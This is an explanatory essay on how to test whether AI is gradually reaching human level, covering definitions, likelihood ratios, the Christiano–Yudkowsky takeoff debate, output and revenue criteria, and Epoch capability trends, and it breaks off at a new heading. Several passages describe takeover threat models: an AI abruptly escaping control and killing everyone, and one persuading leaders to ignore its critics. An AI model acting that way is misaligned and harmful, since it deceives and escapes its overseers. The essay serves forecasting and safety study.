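# How to test whether a gradual transition to human-level machine intelligence is underway

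## What the claim says and what a test must do

Human-level machine intelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most of the work people do with their minds at least as well as a typical person. Many AI researchers and company leaders expect it to develop step by step from existing systems, with no single start date. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that he no longer thought of its arrival as "like a moment in time" and doubted that people would agree even on the year. In the 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, Steve Newman expects human-level AI to arrive as e-commerce did, without a clear date, unlike nuclear weapons, whose era began at 5:29 on a July morning in 1945.

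The claim that a gradual transition to human-level machine intelligence is underway is hard to test because almost any improvement in AI seems to fit it. Testing it requires saying what would count as human level and what could happen instead, then looking for observations that would differ between the two cases.

Most of the existing systems in question are built around a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. With enough text and computation, this training yields a program that can answer questions, translate and write software. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the program attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps with little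 or no human oversight. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the examples of creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare successive models.

### What counts as human level

One widely used version of the claim counts professions. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to about 550 people, many of them AI researchers. They thought the phrase "human-level intelligence" was elusive and likely to put some respondents off, so they coined "high-level machine intelligence" for any system that can do the work of "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. One expert replied that they could not tell what a typical human is. The word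 "most" was also ambiguous. It can refer to most entries in a list of occupations or to the occupations in which most people work, and Müller and Bostrom later conceded that it might have been better to specify. The two readings can easily give different results, because a machine that mastered every specialised branch of engineering would cover many occupations but replace few workers.

Later surveys used the same name for a stricter standard. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked about machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) used the same standard and told respondents to consider whether such machines would be feasible, regardless of how quickly they were adopted. A machine could meet Müller and Bostrom's definition years before meeting this one.

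OpenAI's charter weighs work by its economic value, describing "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This has the same problem with "most" and also requires autonomy, so a tool that needs constant supervision fails however good its output is. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) asks instead whether a system matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores it with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. The paper excludes physical skills and warns that the score does not directly predict automation. A system might reason, remember and perceive as well as an educated adult but lack the specialist knowledge employers pay for, while a system with a poor memory might still do valuable work.

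Human-level machine intelligence is more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly the same thing. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that the term AGI caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on narrow projects such as the chess machine Deep Blue. Mitchell said its usual meaning later shrank to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection, as robots continued to struggle with physical objects. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the term for median human performance on most cognitive tasks. Other definitions, which *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) labels "adaptive generalists", emphasize how efficiently a system learns in unfamiliar surroundings.

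The choice among these matters. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that when Microsoft researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. Wording can also move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 expert survey, the forecast date for even odds of high-level machine intelligence was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which sounds much the same, it was 2116.

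A test for human-level intelligence needs only a stated group of people, a stated set of tasks and a rule about tools and time. Some critics conclude that the concept of "human-level" is hopeless. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools to serve as a fixed reference point, and that human competence is itself specialised. This is a good objection to a mathematical definition, but a weaker one to a test of this kind. The test also doesn't have to settle whether the machine thinks the way people do, because only results matter for whether human-level intelligence has arrived. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) separates human-like intelligence, which uses processes comparable to people's, from human-level intelligence, which reaches comparable results.

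Two complications remain whichever version one picks, the first of which is cost. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that can do what a person does at any price from one that can do it at a person's wage. The expensive machine may already be a security problem, but only the cheap one will replace many workers.

The other complication is that machines reach human level at different skills at different times. AI Impacts pointed out that a machine at least as good as people at every mental skill would be far better than people at many of them. Genewein and colleagues expect this of the first AGI because current models already exceed people in many respects. So the arrival of human-level abilities will look spread out even if the last stretch is abrupt. A few missing abilities could keep machines from doing most whole jobs and then appear together.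 Seeing machines pass people at some skills before others is therefore weak evidence for a gradual transition.

### The claim and its rivals

The claim that a gradual transition is underway contains three statements that can fail separately.

One is that human-level machine intelligence will come from further development of today's methods. A Google DeepMind safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), adopts a similar working assumption and describes what would refute it. Progress with current methods might nearly stop too early, or a new approach might replace them. A replacement could happen without any slowdown, so a chart of capability over time might not reveal it. The plan defines current methods broadly, including large-scale computation and data, learning and search, better algorithms, and agents that combine a language model with software tools. Many new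 developments would still fit that definition, so anyone testing this statement has to say beforehand what would count as a new method.

The claim is also that AI reaches human level gradually, through a series of intermediate systems, each somewhat more capable than the last and each having visible effects before the next. Gradual progress can still be fast. The DeepMind plan assumes that general capability rises fairly smoothly with computation, data and research effort, but it expressly makes no such assumption about calendar time. If AI systems took over much of AI research, research effort could multiply very quickly, and progress that looks smooth when plotted against effort would look like a sudden jump when plotted against time. Calendar time also matters because effects take time to become visible, so a test should state whether it measures progress against these inputs or against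 calendar time.

The remaining statement, that the process has already begun, could be false even if the rest is true. Human-level systems might develop smoothly from today's models, while today's models still do too little of what people do for anyone to call it a transition. A gradual process has no obvious starting point, so a test needs a threshold. A reasonable one would be that AI systems already do a measurable share of the work that the chosen definition covers, and that this share is growing.

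The main alternatives to a gradual transition are a sudden transition and a plateau. In a sudden transition, human-level machine intelligence arrives in a large jump that earlier systems and their effects did not foreshadow. The DeepMind plan quotes a 1959 speculation of this kind by the mathematician I. J. Good. He thought a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near some critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. On the plateau hypothesis, progress from existing methods stalls below human level until someone finds a new idea. A plateau can also end in a sudden transition, if the new idea brings a large jump after years of stagnation. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), some AI researchers saw a fairly clear, continuous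 path to automating AI research, while others saw large obstacles, which one participant thought would take a "quantum leap" to overcome.

Exponential growth so far does not rule out a later plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) models capability as a product of S-shaped curves, each of which rises, passes a point of fastest growth and levels off. It proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the product grows exponentially at first and flattens once the last curve has passed its point of fastest growth. Some people declared in 2022 that deep learning, the technique underlying language models, was reaching diminishing returns. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) finds that progress has so far overtaken each predicted plateau, but grants that one could still come. A shortage of data could cause one, and the paper cites a projection that AI training will use up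 the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. A plateau prediction is among the easier ones to refute if it gives a date and a level. Without them, it is compatible with any amount of progress short of human level.

### In the laboratory, on release, in use

People who argue about when AI will reach some level often have different dates in mind. A capability first exists inside a company's laboratory. The company may later release a product that has it, and wide use comes later still. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its deployment and the start of measurable effects on society. They point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 may both be right. (Language models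 wrote most of the report's first draft, and people checked it before the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published it.)

It is uncertain how long the gaps last. Sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after American factories began to adopt electricity. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, though signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganising a factory.

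Cost alone can keep a laboratory achievement out of general use. Newman imagined a human-level system that would be a curiosity at $1,000 an hour but would transform the economy at $1 an hour. Based on 2023 trends, Newman assumed that the cost would fall tenfold every two years and estimated that the drop would take six years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year or more, which would shorten the wait to about five years. They also cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell even faster. Reliability problems, regulation and customers' habits can each add further delay.

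These dates matter for testing because different measurements track different ones. Benchmark results for public models track release, and statistics on output and employment track use. Outsiders learn about the laboratory stage mostly from what companies choose to disclose. If a company keeps a model to itself for a year and then releases it, the public sees a jump even if progress in the laboratory was steady. Slow adoption can instead hide progress, since the economic figures can stay flat while the models keep improving.

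### When an observation counts as evidence

It is not enough for an observation to fit the gradual hypothesis. It has to fit better than it fits a rival, and the likelihood ratio measures how much better. To compare the gradual hypothesis with a plateau, for instance, one divides the probability of the observation under the first by its probability under the second:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | gradual) ÷ P(observation | plateau)

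The vertical bar means "given that this hypothesis is true". A ratio of 1 leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged. A ratio of 6 multiplies the odds in favour of the gradual hypothesis by six, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose somebody starts out thinking the three hypotheses equally probable. A company then releases a model that completes 60% of a fixed set of week-long office projects, after its two previous models completed 20% and 40%. With invented but not absurd probabilities for that observation, the sums look like this:

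| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of the observation under the hypothesis | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual transition | 33% | 60% | 67% |
| Sudden transition | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Plateau | 33% | 10% | 11% |

The last column is the product of the two figures before it, rescaled so that the results add up to 100%. The likelihood ratio is 3 for gradual against sudden and 6 for gradual against plateau, so the observation is stronger evidence against a plateau than against a sudden transition. In real cases the middle column is a matter of judgement, and people will fill it in differently, but they can see which number they disagree about.

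A six-month rise in scores on some popular benchmark is, alone, weak evidence. It is likely under all three hypotheses, and about equally so, because ordinary improvement can continue until a jump or until a plateau a year or two ahead. If all three rows are set to 95%, every probability stays at 33%. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about the dispute over whether current methods will suffice. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so the informative question is whether the gains carry over to tasks that are new to the models.

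An observation can also help distinguish one pair of hypotheses while barely helping with another. If AI systems improved steadily to just short of human level, the plateau hypothesis would become very unlikely, but the last step could still be a jump.

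## What gradual and sudden arrival predict differently

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Both think that AI will end up far beyond human ability. Christiano expects a gradual transition, which he calls a slow takeoff, in which AI transforms the world before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky expects ordinary economic growth until some AI system abruptly escapes human control and kills everyone. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about whether weaker systems will radically change the world before AI far exceeds human ability. Their positions should therefore imply different observations before AI reaches that point.

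### Whether worse versions come first

Christiano argues that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. If both claims are true, very useful systems will come before overwhelming ones. If an AI that could take over the world is worth a huge investment, half that sum six months earlier would probably have bought a system that made its owner a fortune, so investors would already have funded one. Christiano thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception.

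Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online after Yudkowsky responded point by point to Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky accepted that any powerful system will have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. For example, a year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each splitting atom sets off 0.999 others on average, but keeps growing at 1.001, even though the two reactor designs are almost identical.

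Yudkowsky's main example is the human brain. In his account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Scott Alexander notes that neuron counts roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so simple changes that would have made them much better at both could go unused for a long time. AI developers, he argued, are trying to make their systems useful and would adopt such changes early.

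Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change to a brain can open up a very wide range of abilities. That seems right, and it means a sudden transition could happen. But it is much weaker evidence about how likely one is, because it doesn't show how often such changes remain undiscovered when thousands of engineers are looking for them.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where breakthroughs come from. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, improved on earlier programs very quickly. Christiano attributed this to a large laboratory taking on work that individual programmers had been doing, and he expects few such leaps once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Yudkowsky thinks important prototypes often appear outside the areas that receive most of the investment. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for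 a tiny part of all spending on travelling machines, and he thinks a trillion dollars could likewise be spent on AI while the decisive system came from a neglected part of the field. So far the most capable AI systems have come from some of the biggest spenders, as Christiano's argument requires. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky, because his claim is about a system nobody has built yet.

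Yudkowsky doubts that the economy will reflect the technology's progress, even if that progress is smooth. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when approval takes years. A company whose technology is about to end the world might be able to build a true self-driving car with it, but regulators would not have approved the car by then.

For these reasons the two men had trouble finding anything to bet on. As Alexander summarised it, Christiano expects steady growth, while Yudkowsky expects steady growth until we suddenly die, so their predictions are the same until then. They eventually chose to bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that an AI would win gold by the end of 2025, and Christiano at first gave less than 4%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal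 scores in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky as a forecaster, but it has little bearing on takeoff. Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect, and Alexander recommended only a small update towards Yudkowsky if it happened.

### The output-doubling criterion

Christiano's test uses world output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year. He predicts that output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Alexander puts the current doubling time at roughly 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

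Economic history mostly fits the pattern. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for cases in which world output doubled over some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It finds one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a second, less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. A sudden transition by Christiano's criterion would therefore be very unusual but apparently not unprecedented, although the estimates for prehistory are sparse.

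Whether AI would meet the criterion depends on how fast its output grows. The simplest model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output stay fixed at 1, let AI output be *a*, and let AI output grow *k*-fold each year. Total output doubles over the following year when

1 + *ka* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*k* − 2).

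The first one-year doubling of total output thus starts when AI output is 1/(*k* − 2) of human output. (If *k* is 2 or less, total output never doubles in a year, because AI output at most doubles and human output does not grow.) Four years earlier AI output was negligible, so total output was close to 1. Total output has doubled since then only if AI output has reached about the level of human output, which requires *k* to be about 3 or less.

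| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output relative to human output when the first one-year doubling starts | Growth of total output over the previous four years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 2.9-fold | Gradual |
| 3-fold | 100% | 2.0-fold | Borderline |
| 4-fold | 50% | 1.5-fold | Sudden |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 1.1-fold | Sudden |

Christiano worked through the threefold case in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post arguing that AI could develop gradually yet have no major effect on output until shortly before it becomes transformative. With fixed human output, the threefold case falls just short of a doubling. If human output grows by 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2-fold.

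The fourfold case shows a weakness of the criterion. AI output rises smoothly and already equals an eighth of human output a year before the first one-year doubling starts. Few people would say this transition came without warning, yet the criterion classifies it as sudden. The criterion measures how steeply output rises, so it can't distinguish a very steep curve from a jump.

Real economies are also more complicated than the model. People and AI systems often produce more together than they would separately, and Christiano expects this to slow takeoff considerably. Factories and computers take time to build, and investment in AI can't keep growing at its early pace. But much of the AI workforce might work on improving AI, which would speed up progress before the rest of the economy changed much. After weighing these factors, Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff by his own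 criterion from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Almost all of that was for cases close to the boundary, and he gave less than 10% to more abrupt ones. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had given the gradual outcome a 69% chance when Alexander wrote in 2022.

"Slow" is a misleading word for a gradual takeoff. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. If that revolution took about 150 years, a slow takeoff would last between 18 months and 15 years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that policymakers will take the word to mean they have more time. A gradual takeoff might even finish earlier than a sudden one, since developers would be using AI to improve AI for more of the process.

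Stating a starting point, an end point and the time between them avoids some of the confusion. Tom Davidson does this in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which measures the time from AI that could readily perform 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that could perform all of them. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, Davidson gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% that it takes less than a year, 50% that it takes less than three and 80% that it takes less than ten. This measure depends on what AI can do, so slow adoption does not distort it, but someone has to estimate the percentages of tasks.

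### Decisive events before output changes

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has a more basic objection to using output. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argues that the point of no return matters most, meaning the point when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI cause both that point and faster economic growth, but the two may depend on different AI abilities and follow after different delays, so growth may not speed up first.

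AI might become politically powerful before it has large effects on the economy. The skills needed to win a political struggle could be easier to develop than those needed to run most of an economy. A single very capable system that cost a million dollars a day to run could advise a government, but replacing workers requires systems cheaper than the workers. Governments in a cold war might keep their best AI off the market. And an AI with harmful aims would not need to conquer anything at first if it could persuade those in charge to keep ignoring people who worried about it.

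Kokotajlo also points to colonial history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend and did not pick up strongly until around 1850. Someone tracking only total output would have missed this large shift of power. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, because other historical cases might point the other way.

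Output growth can also make a sudden arrival look gradual. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon escapes human control, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This counts as gradual under Christiano's criterion, although the decisive advance was abrupt.

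Kokotajlo would judge a takeoff by the conditions leading up to the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether the important systems differ from one another, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has already become. These conditions are closer to what people care about but harder to score. Christiano was not persuaded and still expects growth to speed up first. Kokotajlo reports Christiano's argument that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one arrives.

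Neither Christiano nor Kokotajlo can settle the order of events by argument, and Kokotajlo doesn't claim to. But Kokotajlo's objection does limit what we can learn from output about a transition in progress. Christiano's criterion would also confirm a gradual transition only late. World output is still growing by only a few per cent a year, and it would have to double within four years to meet the criterion. By then the transition would be obvious without the test.

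### An earlier test from revenue

In 2023 Christiano suggested looking at AI revenue instead. If the transition is gradual, revenue from general-purpose AI should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. If it is sudden, revenue should be smaller when growth becomes explosive, but it is unclear how much smaller. To represent that uncertainty, Christiano spread the sudden view's forecast from $10 million, about what a team of ten might earn, to $10 trillion, and gave each tenfold increase in revenue the same one-in-six chance of containing the point where explosive growth begins.

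Suppose revenue reaches $100 billion and no break has come. That is four of the six tenfold steps, so two thirds of the forecast has already failed, and the sudden view gave only a one-third chance of getting this far. The gradual view made it practically certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3 to 1 in favour of the gradual view. More generally, for yearly revenue of *R* dollars within the range,

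likelihood ratio = 6 ÷ (13 − log₁₀ *R*).

| Yearly AI revenue without a break | Share of the sudden view's forecast used up | Ratio in favour of the gradual view |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 |

Christiano guessed that revenue would be around $1 billion in 2023 and thought it was on track for $10 billion within two or three years. If revenue of $100 billion is three times as likely under the gradual view as under the sudden view, reaching it would be useful but not overwhelming evidence for the gradual view. Someone who was 90% sure of the sudden view, with the gradual view as the only alternative, would still be 75% sure of it afterward.

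Revenue is a somewhat unreliable measure because it depends on accounting details, such as whether a company sells AI services or uses them internally. Christiano suggested that spending on AI might be a steadier measure. A more serious difficulty, raised by one critic, is that the sudden view makes no forecast about today's AI, because it concerns a different kind of system that does not exist yet. Similarly, the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, so it would be wrong to treat it as predicting an even spread of half-lives and then mark it down when most of them turned out false. On this view, today's systems could become as important as the internet and then level off, and a different kind of AI could still arrive suddenly.

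The critic is right about the numbers, because the result depends on a range that nobody on the sudden side had proposed. The critic pointed out that translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, so it was always obvious that AI short of human level could earn at least $1 billion. If the range starts there, only half the forecast falls below $100 billion, and the ratio drops from 3 to 2. With the original bottom but a top of $100 trillion, a change Christiano was willing to accept, the ratio is about 2.3.

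But the sudden view cannot be compatible with every level of AI revenue. Although a theory about how some future AI will work may have no implications for present sales, a claim that takeoff will be sudden does, because it implies that earlier systems will not already have transformed the world. Christiano made this point in reply, and it seems correct. If AI of the present kind were earning tens of trillions of dollars a year, a new kind of AI might still bring a further leap, but AI would already have transformed the world. Revenue must therefore start to count against the sudden view at some level below that, and the view's defenders should specify the level.

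Yudkowsky had given a partial answer in the 2021 exchange. When Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars going into AI research and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky called it "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. But he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big business in ten years without AGI. His examples included self-driving cars, much better coding assistants and a hundred-billion-dollar industry in chatbot companions.

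Revenues above $100 billion are therefore a better test of the two views. If Yudkowsky would have given an 80% chance of revenue reaching $100 billion before the break, reaching it favours the gradual view by only 1.25 to 1. If he would have given a 10% chance of it reaching several trillion, reaching that would favour the gradual view by 10 to 1. Both percentages are invented, but what he said does imply that the higher revenue would be stronger evidence. Christiano's 3 to 1 is fair for someone who had no idea how much weaker AI would earn, but it is too high for Yudkowsky's stated view at $100 billion.

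One version of the sudden view is that today's AI could eventually earn trillions, but a far more capable system will arrive before it has time to. Someone who holds this view would also expect revenue to rise until then, so rising revenue barely tests it. The disagreement with the gradual view is mainly about dates.

Until a break occurs, the test can only produce evidence for the gradual view. The sudden view holds that a break could come at any time, so each year without one counts against it. If an overwhelming AI appeared while revenue was still small, the evidence for the sudden view would come all at once.

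Whether AI revenue grows smoothly might provide evidence sooner. Christiano argued that if a world-ending system can come out of nowhere, products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes do so too. He predicted that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, would rise quickly to somewhat under $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two years. He also doubted that revenue was the right measure, since competition can hold down what companies earn from even a very valuable product. Christiano also worried that programmers might adopt a much better assistant slowly, which would make a jump in its abilities look like steady growth in its sales.

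## Jumps and changes of pace in capability trends

Sales can grow smoothly even when ability jumps, so measuring ability is a more direct test. If researchers have scored successive AI models on one scale for several years, a sudden transition should eventually produce a discontinuity in the scores, a single step equal to many months or years of earlier progress. A gradual transition that speeds up or slows down would instead produce a trend break, a lasting change in slope without a large step.

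To measure a discontinuity, one fits a line to the earlier scores, extends it to the date of the new model and divides the gap by the earlier rate of progress:

size of jump in years = (new score − score on the old trend) ÷ old gain per year

On an index that gains 15 points a year, a model that scores 10 points above trend is a jump of eight months of progress. If the index starts gaining 30 points a year and keeps doing so, that is a trend break, even if no single model stands out.

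You can't always distinguish a jump from a change of pace by looking at one score. The best model could be 10 points above the old trend because of a single jump, or because the rate of progress doubled eight months earlier. A year later, the gap would still be 10 points after a single jump, but 25 points if the faster rate had continued. The gap may also shrink if the jump brought later progress forward. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos ran ahead of trend on programming tasks, the writer Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might have caused this effect by increasing its training computation by an unusually large amount. Todd also thought that the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic had been behind and was catching up.

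The size of a jump also depends on which curve is used to extrapolate the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against a linear or exponential trend, it was about 400 years early. But the sizes of the warships used for comparison had followed something closer to a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a particular date. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

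### How often technologies jump

The steamship example comes from AI Impacts' search for jumps in past technologies, which Grace (2020) summarised in *Discontinuous progress in history*. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technological changes that might have been abrupt. They measured 38 trends. They called a discontinuity large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if they judged that it clearly departed from the past trend.

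Ten events passed both tests: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures. About 32% of the trends had at least one such jump. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that the researchers deliberately looked for abrupt cases, so this share is at best an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those were large and robust, which would make the share 8%.

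An average trend had a much lower chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, about 0.1%, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress Grace measured.

Jumps were most common in features of products, such as the size of ships, and less common in measures of overall performance. Some of these features may have jumped because nobody had tried hard to improve them before. The Paris Gun fired a shell 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. But it was built to frighten Parisians, and its designers accepted a small payload and poor accuracy. Grace leaves open whether trends jump less when people put more effort into them. If they do, that would support Christiano's view that heavy investment makes leaps in AI unlikely.

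Other jumps came from thresholds. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Missiles brought a similar jump, which Grace notes could have been predicted by anyone watching the speed of rockets. A missing ability, such as reliability over long tasks, could create a similar threshold for AI, so researchers should track the separate abilities as well as the overall result.

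Grace also found that 15 of the 38 trends changed pace sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is often the start of faster progress.

Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* had a substantial jump. AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and computer chess improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead in 2008 stands out. But the study is a poor guide to AI because it measures jumps in years of progress at the previous rate. Explosives had improved only about fourfold in the thousand years before nuclear weapons, so a jump of centuries was easy to achieve. AI changes so fast that a jump of three years would be extraordinary, yet the study requires ten years for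 even a moderate discontinuity.

### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark is too short-lived for this kind of test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale.

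The method starts with scores between 0 and 1, with at least four benchmarks for each model. It assumes that each model has one underlying ability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A computer then finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, it rates the second as harder. A new model tested only on the hard benchmarks can therefore share a scale with an old one tested only on the easy ones, provided enough other models were tested on both.

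Finally, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The scale has no maximum and no mark for human level.

In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data, lists the latest record as 174. By mid-November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

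The rise from 166 to 174, equivalent to about seven months of progress at the recent rate, may be partly or wholly an artefact of changes to the index. On 4 November Epoch switched to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each score. The scale also appears to have changed, since Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122, compared with 126 in the September data. A fair comparison would use scores for both new models from the same version of the index.

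### Tests for a change of slope

Epoch has tested the index for a trend break several times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025, tried 5,000 possible dates for a break and kept the one that gave the smallest errors. In the best fit, the rate rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year in April 2024.

A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the researchers penalised it for its extra flexibility. The bent line still scored better, by 5.7 to 1 on one standard measure, which works roughly like a likelihood ratio, and by 13.5 to 1 on another. The date of the bend is much less certain than the speed-up. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data gave a 90% range of March 2023 to August 2024 for the date, and a range of 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up.

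That analysis did not compare the bend with a smooth curve, but Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and checked how well each predicted the next six months. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for the rest. The reasoning models had made a one-off jump and were then improving two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that it did so abruptly.

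In the September data, scores rose by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for earlier ones. The data also allow a rough measurement of the jump. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 4 points above the older models' trend in September 2024, which put it about eight months ahead. This was still within the 90% range for the next record on that trend, so the score alone would not have been convincing evidence of a jump. Three months later, o1 scored more than 8 points above the trend, which put it about sixteen months ahead and well outside the range.

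Progress since then has been very steady. None of the 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026 was more than 1.6 points, or about six weeks of progress, above the trend line. Some of that agreement is automatic, because Epoch fitted the line to those same models. GPT-6 Astra is a better test. The line reaches 165.6 when extended to 10 September 2026, and the model's 166 nearly matches that if the score predates the change of method.

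The 2024 episode fits Grace's observation that jumps and faster growth tend to occur together. It also shows that a new training method can put AI more than a year ahead of its old trend without bringing it close to human level.

### What can fake or hide a jump

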